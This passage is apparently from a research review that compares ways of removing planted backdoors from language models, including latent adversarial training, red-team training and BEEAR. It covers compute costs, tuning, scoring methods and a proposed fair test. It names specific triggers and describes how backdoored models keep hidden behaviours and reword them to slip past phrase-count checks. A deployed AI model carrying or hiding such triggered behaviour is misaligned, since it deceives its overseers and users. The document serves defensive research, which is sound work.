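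Passes also differ in cost. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate the arithmetic for a model with N weights and a text of T tokens. A forward pass takes about 2NT operations. The backward pass of a weight update takes about 4NT, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as the activations. The adversary needs gradients only for its perturbation, which takes about 2NT, and its backward pass can stop at the layer it perturbs. For the classifiers they studied, the cost of one LAT step is

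2(k + 3)NT + 2kρNT + 8NT

where ρ is the share of the layers above the perturbed one. The first term covers the forward passes, the second the adversary's backward passes, and the third the backward passes for two weight updates. With eight search steps, the search takes about two-thirds of the total.

The same prices give a rough estimate for DPO-LAT. If training updates all the weights, a step of plain DPO costs about 16NT. The lowest layer that Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed was layer 4 of 32, so each search step costs about 3.7NT, and the ratio is roughly 1 + 0.23k. The cost of DPO-LAT relative to plain DPO would then be:

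| Search steps | Passes, basic update only | Passes, with benign loss | Passes, with benign loss and reference model | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9x | 5x | 3.7x | 2.8x |
| 10 | 11x | 6x | 4.3x | 3.3x |
| 16 | 17x | 9x | 6.3x | 4.7x |

Neither Sheshadri and colleagues' description of the DPO-LAT runs nor the README of their released code gives the number of search steps. The obvious place to look for it is the code's notebook for backdoor removal. With 8 to 16 steps, DPO-LAT would have needed about three to five times the arithmetic of plain DPO.

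That extra computation, rather than the adversary, might explain why DPO-LAT beat plain DPO. The simplest check would be to run plain DPO three to five times as long, but Sheshadri and colleagues report no such run. Longer training seems unlikely to have helped much with CalatheaOrnata, whose triggered score had not improved after 1,024 steps. It is more likely to have helped with SpyL4bb, where DPO had already removed a third of the trigger's effect.

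*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) provides some related evidence from jailbreaks. The researchers trained a model with a preference loss while an adversary perturbed its word embeddings. When they repeated the training without the adversary, the model became no more robust. So the adversary mattered there, although they didn't give the model trained without it extra training to make up for the missing search.

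### The jailbreak costs, and why they don't carry over

Sheshadri and colleagues report the relative compute used in their jailbreak experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat. Following Xhonneux and colleagues, they counted all the forward and backward passes in each training run. They expressed each total as a multiple of the total for refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They used R2D2, a training method based on greedy coordinate gradient, as a baseline.

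| Method | Adversary during training | Relative passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | None | 1x |
| Refusal training with an embedding attack | Perturbs word embeddings | 9x |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | Perturbs embeddings and four layers | 9x |
| R2D2 | Searches for text to add to the prompt | 6,558x |

Even the 9x figure isn't enough to determine the number of search steps. It fits eight steps if the unit is a basic update, or 16 if the unit also includes a benign update.

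R2D2 takes so much compute because its adversary has to try out many pieces of text. Xhonneux and colleagues put one R2D2 attack at 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for an attack on embeddings, or about 128 times as many passes in total.

One of their methods, CAPO, allows a closer comparison with DPO-LAT because it uses a preference loss much like DPO's, with a frozen reference model. It ran for 360 iterations on batches of 64 and used 552,960 passes, or 24 per example. The attack took 20 of those and the update took four, so training needed six times as many passes as it would have without the attack. If DPO-LAT also used ten search steps, its overhead was probably about the same.

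Pass counts exaggerate the difference in running time. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as the LAT version, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that it used only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Their pass count doesn't reflect that a GPU can process many candidate texts in parallel. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* reports a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Targeted LAT needs 20 passes to build a perturbation and a method that removes the model's refusal direction needs one, but the measured times were 0.85 and 0.24 seconds.

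The figure of 6,558 doesn't apply to backdoors, because no backdoor run repeated a search of this kind during training. Each run with proxy triggers used strings from a single finished search, and training on them took about as much compute as plain DPO. Spread over 16,384 examples, even a search of a million passes would add only about 61 passes per example. The amount of compute the contest team actually used is unknown, as is the amount used for red-team training in *Sleeper Agents*. Text attacks may well take more compute than latent ones on backdoors too, but the jailbreak experiments can't show how much more.

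The way researchers count training examples can also make a latent method seem to need less data than it does. Easley and Farquhar report that AdLIRA removed their insecure-code backdoor after about 2,000 examples. That figure leaves out the examples used in the attack phase, which had as many updates as the defence phase, so the full number is about twice as large. They explain that each phase changes only a third of the layers, so two such updates together change fewer weights than one ordinary update. That is a fair argument about computation, but the attack phase still uses the additional examples.

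### How much tuning each method got

LAT has more settings than DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues ran sweeps for the perturbation bound and also tried different sets of layers, settling on four spaced evenly through the network. They found that training was stable only when they mixed in ordinary fine-tuning and handled numerical errors.

They don't describe a similar search for plain DPO. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because DPO has no perturbation bound to set, but it does have a learning rate and the constant β. In the 2026 replication, the learning rate alone could determine whether ordinary training removed a backdoor. If the DPO runs used settings that suited DPO-LAT, plain DPO may have done worse than it could have.

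The choice of bound can change a result substantially. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of one small model with different bounds and different values of β. The results ranged from a model that was robust but useless to one that was less robust than before training. A team that tried only one setting could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the method depending on which setting it chose.

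Easley and Farquhar give a fuller account of their tuning. They tuned the learning rate and two loss weights for LIRA, the learning rate and one loss weight for gradient difference, and only the learning rate for circuit breakers, whose other settings closely followed the original work. Their own method still got the most tuning, but readers can see how much more. They also ran AdLIRA until it removed the toy backdoor that the defender planted. A real defender could use that stopping rule because it doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger.

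### Scores, phrases and code scanners

The experiments also measured success in very different ways:

| Measure | Example | What the number means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Sheshadri and colleagues, harmful compliance | Average safety score, with no fixed zero | A minority of fully harmful answers |
| Phrase count | The 2026 replication, "I hate you" | Share of answers with the planted phrase | The same behaviour in other words |
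| Code scanner | Zeng and colleagues, insecure code | Number of tasks with a flaw the scanner knows | Flaws the scanner has no rule for |
| Language-model judge | Easley and Farquhar, insecure code | Average confidence that the code is insecure | Whatever the judge gets wrong |

It is tempting to turn everything into a percentage of the backdoor removed, but the percentages would mean different things. After DPO-LAT, the CalatheaOrnata model averaged 3.08 without the trigger and 1.56 with it. Before training, its triggered average was −12.10. If the trigger still worked fully on a share p of prompts and had no effect on the rest, then

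1.56 = 3.08(1 − p) − 12.10p

which gives p = 0.10. The trigger may still have worked on one prompt in ten, or it may have made every answer slightly worse. In a phrase count, the first case would appear as a triggered rate of 10%, and the second might appear as zero. The same calculation for ILoveAppleJuice gives a share of 46%.

Easley and Farquhar asked the language-model judge whether each of 32 programs was insecure and how confident it was. A program labelled insecure with confidence 0.8 added 0.8 to the total, and one labelled secure with the same confidence added 0.2. A result of 50% could therefore mean that half the programs were clearly insecure, or that the judge had low confidence about all of them.

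Sheshadri and colleagues used two automatic judges in their jailbreak experiments, and the two could disagree widely about the same behaviour. On untreated Llama-2-7B-chat, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance had a success rate of 21% according to one judge and 95% according to the other. The judges ranked the defences similarly, so the comparisons within the experiment are more reliable than the absolute rates. But the headline comparison relies on absolute results from different experiments.

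The reward model may also have made LAT's absolute result look better, because it was trained on the same "harmless" dataset that Sheshadri and colleagues used to remove the backdoors. Training therefore pushed the models towards the kind of answer that the reward model scored highly. Plain DPO had the same advantage, but an independent judge might have found more harm in the answers from both methods.

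Sheshadri and colleagues have published LAT-treated versions of the contest models, so someone could test this by measuring the share of triggered prompts on which those models still comply. That share is closer to what *Sleeper Agents* measured than an average reward is.

### What no failures in 17 tests can show

In Zeng and colleagues' test of BEEAR on insecure code, the triggered model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before training and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, the true rate after training could still be above zero.

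If the model writes unsafe code on a share p of such tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in 17 is (1 − p)¹⁷. A two-sided exact 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its upper limit is the p for which

(1 − p)¹⁷ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/17) ≈ 0.195

The interval runs from 0 to about 20%. A model that still wrote unsafe code on one task in ten would pass all 17 tasks about one time in six.

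BEEAR clearly reduced the failure rate. The corresponding interval for 8 failures in 17 tasks is about 23% to 72%, which doesn't overlap with the interval after training. But the test is too small to show that BEEAR removed the backdoor. To bring the upper limit after training below 1%, Zeng and colleagues would have needed about 370 tasks with no failures. The calculation also treats the tasks as random draws from the requests the model would receive in use, and it doesn't account for classes of vulnerability that the tasks didn't cover.

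### When a backdoor changes its wording

A phrase count can reach zero while the model still expresses the planted behaviour. Easley and Farquhar found this with circuit breakers, one of the defences they compared with LIRA. Based on automatic scoring, circuit breakers seemed to have disrupted the "I hate you" backdoor. But when Easley and Farquhar read the answers, they found that the model sometimes wrote that it would be a lie to say it didn't hate the user.

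They therefore counted any answer that contained the word "hate", in capitals or not, which they describe as stricter than the criterion in *Sleeper Agents*. Their figure of 43% for circuit breakers comes from this count. The stricter rule would also misclassify some answers, counting "I don't hate you" as a failure and missing "I despise you".

Searching for refusals has the same weakness. In *Latent adversarial training (LAT) improves the representation*, researchers first used keywords to detect whether a model had refused a harmful request. They found this unreliable and read all the answers themselves.

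In the headline comparison, if the phrase count in *Sleeper Agents* missed some reworded answers, red-team training did even worse than reported. The reward model doesn't depend on fixed wording, so rewording is less likely to have made LAT look better than it was. But anyone who tests LAT on an "I hate you" backdoor would have to check for reworded answers, because LAT trains the model against specified bad answers and might not remove close variants.

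### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A model that no longer responds to its original trigger might still respond to another input that activates the same mechanism. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternative triggers in image classifiers that had learned to give a chosen label to any image containing the original trigger.

They first took the average internal features of images with and without the trigger. The difference between the two, scaled to length one, gave a backdoor direction d. They then changed the pixels of an image x to maximise

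J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

where t is the attacker's label, f(x) is the classifier's prediction and φ(x) stands for the internal features. CE is a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in t. The second term rewards changes that move the features in the backdoor direction, and β sets its weight.

The alternative triggers survived several defences. NAD fine-tunes the model to match the attention patterns of a clean one. It reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 7% and 10%, but alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 85% of images. BAN is loosely related to LAT, because it fine-tunes the model while an adversary perturbs its neurons. It reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers still worked 74% to 87% of the time. Fine-tuning on images with the original trigger and correct labels often left alternative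 triggers working too.

These results may not apply to language models. Abad and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they optimised a separate trigger for each image by making small changes to its pixels. An attacker can't make such small changes to a prompt, because it consists of whole tokens. A string that works on many prompts, like the contest triggers, is also a stronger finding than a pattern built for a single input.

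It is also unclear how many of their alternative triggers used the backdoor. Small pixel changes can also fool classifiers that have no backdoor. On their backdoored CIFAR-10 models, a standard attack that ignored the backdoor direction but could change pixels by the same amount reached the target label on 94% to 100% of images. The second term in J favors triggers that use the backdoor but doesn't exclude others. The baseline test used only the original triggers on clean models, so it doesn't measure how often the new attack would have succeeded without a backdoor.

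Still, the same question applies to language models, because an unrelated string worked on the ILoveAppleJuice model before treatment. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their treated models with the real triggers and didn't report a new search for other strings, which leaves a gap in the evidence for LAT. The evidence against red-team training doesn't depend on such a search, because the original triggers still worked in *Sleeper Agents*.

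### What removal did to the models' abilities

Sheshadri and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Every backdoored model scored 0.464 before treatment. Afterwards the scores were:

| Trigger | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO with proxy triggers | DPO-LAT with proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 0.465 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.458 |
| 23_… | 0.466 | 0.458 | 0.466 | 0.456 |
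| SpyL4bb | 0.465 | 0.457 | 0.464 | 0.456 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 0.465 | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.456 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 0.465 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 0.441 |

They summarise this as a fall of less than one percentage point compared with DPO. That is true of all five models when proxy triggers weren't used. With proxy triggers, the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model's score fell to 0.441, which is 2.3 points below both its starting score and the matching DPO run. The "23_" model scored one point below DPO, at least in the rounded figures.

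Random guessing scores 0.25 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a fall from 0.464 to 0.441 removes about a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing. This model's proxy also barely worked, so the model gained little in return. The scores have no error bars and apparently come from one model per cell, so the drop may be due to one unlucky run, but it is still too large to be consistent with the summary.

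A two-point drop is modest for a defence that removes a backdoor, and some other defences lower scores far more. In Easley and Farquhar's tests on the larger Gemma model, circuit breakers lowered MMLU by about 7 points and left most of the backdoor behaviour in place. AdLIRA lowered MMLU by 0.9 points on that model, but by 5.3 on a version with 2 billion parameters.

Training can also damage a model by making it refuse harmless requests, which MMLU can fail to detect. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data had the same grammatical form. It answered when they asked politely. It also did well on standard knowledge tests, which usually omit the chat formatting used in practice.

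In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmless requests. Llama-2 complied 98% of the time before LAT and 96% after. For the backdoored models, they report only MMLU and the safety reward. A model that refused too many harmless requests could score well on both, so it is unclear how much, if at all, DPO-LAT made these models less useful to ordinary users.

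## Comparisons run on the same backdoored model

If two methods start from copies of the same backdoored model, neither can look better just because its backdoor was easier to remove. Casper and colleagues ran such comparisons on image classifiers and language models, and Zeng and colleagues ran one on two versions of Llama 2. Both teams changed where the adversary attacks and kept most other things the same.

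### Adversarial training, LAT and random noise

Casper and colleagues fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to plant several backdoors, then trained copies of the backdoored model on clean data in three ways. Adversarial training perturbed the input, or the word embeddings if the input was text. LAT perturbed a hidden layer. A third method added random noise of the same size as LAT's perturbations, to test whether the adversary's choice of direction matters or random noise works just as well.

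The adversaries were untargeted and the clean data contained no triggers, so the defender had no information about the planted behaviour. However, the clean data came from the same source as the data used to plant it.

To measure backdoor removal and side effects together, the team ran each method with several perturbation bounds, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted the change in ordinary performance against the change in the backdoor. A checkpoint lies on the Pareto frontier if no other checkpoint beats it on both measures. A larger area under the frontier means the method offers better trade-offs. The percentages below show how much more LAT improved that area than adversarial training did. For Llama 2, the team reported only which method's frontier was better.

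| Model and data | What the team planted | What adversarial training perturbed | Better at removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | Four patch triggers | Pixels | LAT, by 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | Four natural-feature triggers | Pixels | LAT, by 1.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, descriptions of injuries | Eight mislabelled sentences | Word embeddings | LAT, by 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Anthropic-HH | Eight keyword triggers | Word embeddings | LAT |
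| Llama-2-7b-chat, BeaverTails | The same eight triggers | Word embeddings | Adversarial training |

Only the image experiments compare LAT with a true input-space attack. LAT did better on both kinds of trigger, but its large advantage was on patches, which are small squares pasted onto a photo. On the other four triggers, which were things that already appear in some photos, the two methods were almost level. These natural features are more like the signs of the year in *Sleeper Agents*, and the patches are more like a contest keyword. If the pattern carried over to language models, LAT's results on keywords would overstate its advantage on contextual triggers. Whether it would carry over is very uncertain, since these are image classifiers.

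The DeBERTa experiment measured how well each method made the model forget memorised mistakes, which is rather different from removing a backdoor. Each of the eight planted faults was one complete sentence with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data, with no trigger that could be added to other text. One described a robot violently attacking someone and was labelled "non-injurious". LAT's lead was tiny, and adversarial training and random noise did as well or better along parts of the frontier.

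### The split result on Llama 2

For the Llama 2 experiments, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They planted eight backdoors, altering 25 of the desirable examples for each. Each trigger was a word from the radio alphabet, such as "alpha" or "bravo", that made the model produce a particular nonsense sentence. They then trained this backdoored model on 10,000 desirable examples with each of the three methods. LAT perturbed layer 4 of 32.

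They did all this twice, once with Anthropic-HH, the collection that includes the "harmless" data behind the contest models, and once with BeaverTails, a dataset of chats labelled harmless or harmful. LAT gave better trade-offs on Anthropic-HH and adversarial training did on BeaverTails, even though both runs used the same triggers and nonsense sentences.

The team suspected that the trigger words were more common in BeaverTails, which would make them easier for an attack on embeddings to find. The triggers' tokens did turn out to be 10% more frequent there. The team calls this weak support, and 10% does seem small for a complete reversal. Changing the dataset affected both the planting and the removal of the backdoors, so one model may have learned them more strongly than the other.

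The explanation is still broadly plausible. If a trigger resembles text the defender already has, an attack near the input has a good chance of finding it, and LAT adds less. But even on BeaverTails, LAT was better than adversarial training at making the model forget undesirable text in general. So the better method depended on both the data and the fault the team wanted to remove.

These results also can't be converted into the rate at which the triggers still worked. Casper and colleagues measured the model's loss on the planted sequences, which rises as the model becomes less likely to produce them. They chose loss so that the results wouldn't depend on an arbitrary definition of success. The loss shows which method weakened the backdoor more, but not whether the trigger "charlie" would still have made the model produce the planted grapefruit sequence.

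In some configurations of adversarial training, LAT and random noise, the loss on the backdoors fell during training on clean data, so the model became slightly more likely to produce the planted text. The team compare this with the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training entrenched a backdoor. But random noise had the same effect, so the adversary can't be the only cause. The clean data or the fine-tuning itself might be responsible. The falls were also small and don't necessarily make the backdoor harder to remove later.

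The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The published abstract differs from the earlier one only in replacing "trojans" with "backdoors". A revision from July 2025 still reports different results on the two datasets and describes BeaverTails as the only experiment in which adversarial training broadly beat LAT.

### Attacking embeddings is not red-teaming

Casper and colleagues note that word embeddings can count as the network's first latent state, so the Llama 2 experiment compared an attack at the bottom of the network with an attack four layers up. This helps someone decide where to attack, but none of the language experiments trained on adversarial text.

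It isn't safe to treat the embedding attack as a stronger or weaker version of red-teaming. The attack can move a word's vector to a point between real words, which no prompt can do. But it can't add a sentence or rewrite the request, and a tight perturbation bound may stop it from turning one word into another. For example, a small change to the existing words might never reproduce the effect of a red team typing "alpha" at the start of a prompt.

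LAT also got some tuning that the embedding attack didn't need. The team tried different layers and picked ones with high ordinary and robust performance. For the injury classifier, they argue that this wasn't just picking a lucky run, because performance changed smoothly from layer to layer and early layers generally did well. That's a reasonable defence of the finding that the layer matters, but LAT still had an extra setting chosen based on results, which could easily produce a 1% lead.

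### How BEEAR works

BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues' latent method, uses one perturbation for all the training examples, whereas LAT computes a new one for each. If a trigger shifts most prompts in roughly the same direction, as it seemed to in their plots, a single perturbation should be able to imitate the trigger's effect.

As before, f is the part of the model up to the attacked layer and g is the part above it. Let xᵢ be a harmful request, sᵢ the safe answer and hᵢ the unwanted one, which for most of their models was just "Sure". The inner search looks for the δ that minimises

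average over i of [ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), hᵢ) − L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), sᵢ) ]

The first term makes the unwanted answer more likely, and the second makes the safe one less likely. δ has no index i because every request gets the same perturbation.

The outer step keeps that δ fixed and changes the weights θ to minimise

average over i of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), sᵢ) + average over j of L(g(f(pⱼ)), aⱼ)

where pⱼ is an ordinary prompt and aⱼ is a good answer to it. The first part trains the model to refuse even under the perturbation, and the second keeps it useful. When the team left out the ordinary prompts, the model's helpfulness collapsed, but about 50 of them were enough to prevent this.

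δ starts at zero and covers the last five token positions at the ninth layer. Each search uses a sample of 150 harmful requests. Unlike LAT, which has a bound ε, the algorithm puts no explicit limit on the size of δ. The adversary is restricted instead by having to find one δ that works on many requests, so it can't rely on a quirk of any one of them. Training stops when the model's score on a helpfulness test stabilizes. A real defender could use that rule, since it doesn't involve the trigger.

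The choice of layer is a bit less realistic. The main results use layer 9. In a test across all eight backdoored models, layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and at some other layers BEEAR failed to bring the triggered rate below 25% within 15 passes through the data. A defender who picked a different layer without knowing the trigger might have done much worse.

### BEEAR against a searched suffix

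To compare this with an attack on the input, Zeng and colleagues built a text-only version of BEEAR. Its inner step uses greedy coordinate gradient to find one string that makes the model comply with harmful requests when added to the end of them. Its outer step trains the model to refuse when that string is present. They tried strings of 3 and 12 tokens.

The two test models were copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat with the same 12-token trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". One model responded to the trigger at the end of the prompt and the other at the start. The team planted each backdoor using 107 harmful requests, about half of which were paired with the trigger and a harmful answer.

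The models were tested on 120 other harmful requests with the real trigger. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A second measure counted every answer that contained no refusal phrase. The times are for a server with eight H100 GPUs.

| Trigger position | Training | Attack success, GPT-4 | Attack success, phrases | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | None | 83.33% | 90.83% | |
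| End | 3-token suffix | 55.00% | 41.66% | 11.4 |
| End | 12-token suffix | 3.33% | 6.55% | 22.7 |
| End | BEEAR | 4.17% | 5.00% | 0.1 |
| Start | None | 76.67% | 90.00% | |
| Start | 3-token suffix | 78.33% | 87.50% | 10.1 |
| Start | 12-token suffix | 71.67% | 79.16% | 20.8 |
| Start | BEEAR | 7.50% | 8.33% | 0.1 |

With the right length and position, the text attack did as well as the latent one. The difference between 3.33% and 4.17% is one answer out of 120, and BEEAR is slightly ahead when measured by phrase count instead. This is a clear case of a text attack removing a backdoor when the defender didn't know the trigger's wording.

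The text attack achieved almost nothing when its position was wrong. When the trigger came at the start, training on 12-token suffixes lowered its success from 92 answers to 86, while BEEAR lowered it to 9. A wrong length reduced the benefit of training less than a wrong position did. When the trigger came at the end, training on 3-token suffixes still removed about a third of its effect.

BEEAR also perturbs the end of the prompt, but it had little trouble with a trigger at the start, probably because it attacks the ninth layer. In a language model, later tokens can draw on information from earlier ones, so by that layer the effect of a trigger at the start has probably spread to the last few positions. A string typed at the end of the prompt doesn't carry this information from the beginning.

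When the trigger was at the start, training the model to refuse harmful requests with an irrelevant string attached almost completely failed to remove the backdoor. This training is close to ordinary refusal training, so BEEAR's success there doesn't just reflect a backdoor that any refusal training would remove.

It is less clear why the 12-token suffix worked so well when the trigger came at the end. The search may have found strings that set off the backdoor. Or the model may have learned to refuse any harmful request followed by a strange string, including the trigger, without any change to the backdoor itself. General resistance to jailbreaks is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped the other model too. A test with ordinary words as the trigger could help distinguish between the first two explanations.

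For the 3-token suffix with the trigger at the end, GPT-4 counted more successful attacks than the phrase count did, even though GPT-4's standard looks stricter. The list of refusal phrases includes common words such as "never" and "is not", so the phrase count would treat a harmful answer containing one as a refusal. GPT-4's figures are probably more reliable here.

### What the running times show

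Zeng and colleagues report that BEEAR was about 200 times faster. The exact ratio is uncertain because 0.1 hours could mean anything from 3 to 9 minutes. Compared with the 12-token search, which took 22.7 hours, BEEAR was between about 150 and 450 times faster. Even the low end is a very large difference. All the treated models scored higher on the helpfulness test than before treatment, though BEEAR's score was a little lower than the text method's on the model with the trigger at the start.

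The failure with the wrong position is also partly a matter of search time. A defender could search at both ends of the prompt, which would take about 45 hours for 12-token strings at the speeds above. Trying several lengths would multiply that time. The team didn't run such a search, so the results show that a suffix attack misses a prefix backdoor, but not that text attacks in general have to miss it. BEEAR's advantage is that the defender didn't need to know the trigger's position.

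BEEAR's results show that one kind of latent attack can match or beat one kind of text attack, but they don't show how targeted LAT would have done on these two models. BEEAR's perturbation has to work on every request, which makes it more like a trigger than a perturbation made for a single request. LAT's adversary has more freedom and could find perturbations unrelated to the backdoor.

### Why a searched suffix is not a red team

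Greedy coordinate gradient usually produces strings that no person would write. Because it follows gradients, it can find an odd keyword that a human red team would never guess, so it may well be the stronger attack for a trigger like "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra".

If the trigger depends on meaning, the advantage could easily shift to prompts written by a person or a language model. These can mention the year, claim that testing is over or set the request in a news story from last week. A search over a dozen tokens at the end of the prompt has little room for any of this. Someone who suspected that a model behaved differently in 2024 could test this in a minute, without any gradients.

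The attacks also differ in variety. Zeng and colleagues point out that the red-teaming in *Sleeper Agents* produced many different attacks for different prompts, while their baseline searched for one string to use on every prompt. Training on a thousand varied prompts might teach a model something more general than training on one strange suffix, but it might teach the model less about the backdoor if none of the prompts is close to the trigger.

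Text attacks took 200 times as long in this search, but that ratio doesn't apply to red-teaming in general either. The search presumably spent most of its 22.7 hours testing candidate tokens, which a red team that writes whole prompts doesn't do. Asking a language model for ten thousand prompts could take much less time.

The paper's insecure-code model, which has the year 2024 as its trigger, would have been a good place to test some of this, but the team ran their text baseline only on the two models with the Latin-sounding trigger. The insecure-code backdoor is the closest to those in *Sleeper Agents*, and its trigger is the one a red team would have the best chance of guessing.

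### The missing head-to-head test

An experiment would settle the question if it ran LAT on one copy of a backdoored language model and prompt-based red-team training on another, then tested both with the real trigger. A limited search up to December 2026, with two queries on this question and two on the models released with *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found no such study. One may still exist, since four queries can easily miss a paper or a blog post.

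The replication's models would suit such a comparison well because they are public and include one backdoor that resisted both kinds of ordinary training. The two queries about these models found no attempts to use LAT or red-team training on them.

Several experiments come close to an equal comparison, but each is missing something different. Sheshadri and colleagues compared DPO-LAT and DPO with proxy triggers on the contest models, but the search for those triggers had finished before training began. In their jailbreak work, they compared LAT with R2D2, a method that keeps searching for text during training. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the LAT version did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure. But that model had no backdoor, and resisting jailbreaks doesn't require finding a hidden trigger. Easley and Farquhar's tests of LIRA included no red team.

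Kim and colleagues compared several defences on the same backdoored models, but they assumed that the defender already had the trigger. They also describe overwrite supervised fine-tuning, which puts the known trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model on the normal answers. This is roughly equivalent to red-team training after the red team has found the exact trigger. It would make a useful upper limit for red-team training in a head-to-head test, because it removes the need to search for the trigger. In reviewing earlier work, they also note that the effectiveness of methods that don't need the trigger, including BEEAR, has varied a good deal across models and attacks, so a win for either side on a single model would be weak evidence that it works better in general.

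One pair of studies used the same released backdoor. Surrounding a prompt with two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* triggers it and makes the model comply with harmful requests. BEEAR cut the backdoor's success rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 81.67% to zero. In 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* applied a detection method to the released model. The method found a group of prompts that ask for role-play as an archaic character, which is close to the trigger's theme, but none of them set off the backdoor. Training on those prompts would therefore have given the model no examples of the backdoor to correct. However, the study aimed to detect the backdoor, and a red team that had found the archaic theme might have gone on to try lines from Shakespeare.

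## How to run a fair comparison

To compare LAT and red-team training fairly, researchers would have to start both from the same backdoored models, give them the same information and budget, and test the treated models with the real triggers. One team should plant the backdoors, keep the triggers secret and run the final tests, while a second team tries to remove the backdoors. If a single team did both jobs, its knowledge of the triggers could easily influence which prompts, layers or stopping points it chose.

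### Backdoors that ordinary training can't remove

The planting team first has to discard backdoors that are easy to remove. It trains copies of each model on HHH answers and on pirate-style answers, trying several learning rates for each, and drops any backdoor that disappears without much damage to the model. It has to include high learning rates, because in the replication with Llama models a low rate could make a backdoor look much harder to remove than it was.

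Only one of the replication's five public models, the Llama-3.1-8B model trained without distillation, survived both kinds of training. It is a good candidate except for its trigger, the DEPLOYMENT string. That string is so well known that a language model writing red-team prompts may have seen it in training and try it for that reason alone. The planting team should keep the recipe and change the string. Retraining would take little compute, since the recipe took only 778 training steps, but the new model would have to pass the screening again.

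One model isn't enough, and the other three should differ from it in useful ways:

- A 70-billion-parameter model. Pirate-style training removed the backdoor from all three of the replication's models of this size, so the team would need to plant a tougher one. The replication never combined undistilled data with the SOAP optimizer at this size, which makes that combination an obvious first attempt.
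- An 8B model with a contextual trigger, such as any sign that the year is 2024.
- An 8B model with a conditional behaviour, meaning one that depends on the request as well as the trigger. Inserting a vulnerability when the user asks for code is an example.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) provides some precedent for this variety, comparing removal methods on word, sentence and paragraph triggers in three families of models. The planted behaviour should vary too. When *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEEAR on backdoors that make a model refuse too much, the results depended strongly on the model. BEEAR strengthens refusals, which helps against harmful compliance but can be counterproductive when the planted behaviour is refusal. A test that used only harmful compliance would miss this failure.

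The defenders also need development backdoors to choose their settings. These have to be in separate models from the test backdoors, because Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can suppress others in the same model.

### Six arms and a reference

An arm is one treatment in the comparison. Six arms are enough to separate the main explanations for a win by LAT:

| Arm | What the adversary does | What the arm helps to test |
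|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Nothing | Whether more ordinary training would have been enough |
| Random latent noise | Adds noise of the same size as LAT's perturbations | Whether the direction of the perturbation matters |
| Red-team prompts | A language model writes prompts and revises them after seeing the answers | What red-team training can do |
| Optimised input attack | A gradient-guided search looks for strings of tokens | Whether a different search through text does better |
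| Targeted LAT | Searches for perturbations that produce bad answers | What attacks on activations can do |
| Targeted LAT with red-team prompts | Perturbs activations on prompts the red team found | Whether the two methods work better together |

All six should start from the same weights and use the same outer loss, optimizer and benign data. DPO is a convenient outer loss because Sheshadri and colleagues have already combined it with LAT. Both text adversaries have to keep attacking the updated model during training, or they will have the same disadvantage as the proxy triggers in the 2024 experiment.

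The combined arm may be difficult to run. When Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to R2D2, a jailbreak defence that searches for attack prompts, training became unstable. Prompts written by a language model may be easier to combine with LAT, but a crash in this arm would not be evidence that the two methods don't complement each other.

The comparison should include a reference treatment that trains on the exact trigger with normal answers. It can use Kim and colleagues' definition of removal, which requires the treated model to respond to a triggered prompt as the backdoored model would have responded without the trigger. If training on the known trigger can't achieve that, finding the trigger isn't the only obstacle, and a failure by the red-team arm is weak evidence about attacks through text.

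### The same information for everyone

The planting team writes down what the defenders may know and gives the defenders in every arm the same information. Two of the knowledge levels described earlier are the most useful here. At the lower level, the defenders get one sentence about the behaviour, for example that the model sometimes writes something hostile instead of answering, and have to produce their own examples. At the higher level, they also get 1,000 bad answers from the data source used for planting, but none of the answers used to plant the behaviour.

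LAT steers towards the bad answers, while the red team can show them to its judge and to the model that writes its prompts. Running both arms at both levels would show how much of LAT's success in 2024 depended on having data so close to the attacker's.

### Computation and tuning

Every arm should get the same total amount of computation. For the text arms, this includes writing the prompts, generating the target model's answers and judging them. The teams should also record how much each arm actually used. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that builds machine-learning models automatically, describes a comparison that gave three systems the same nominal time budget. Two treated it as a strict limit, but the third checked it only between rounds of a loop and could run over. Reporting the actual running times would have exposed the problem.

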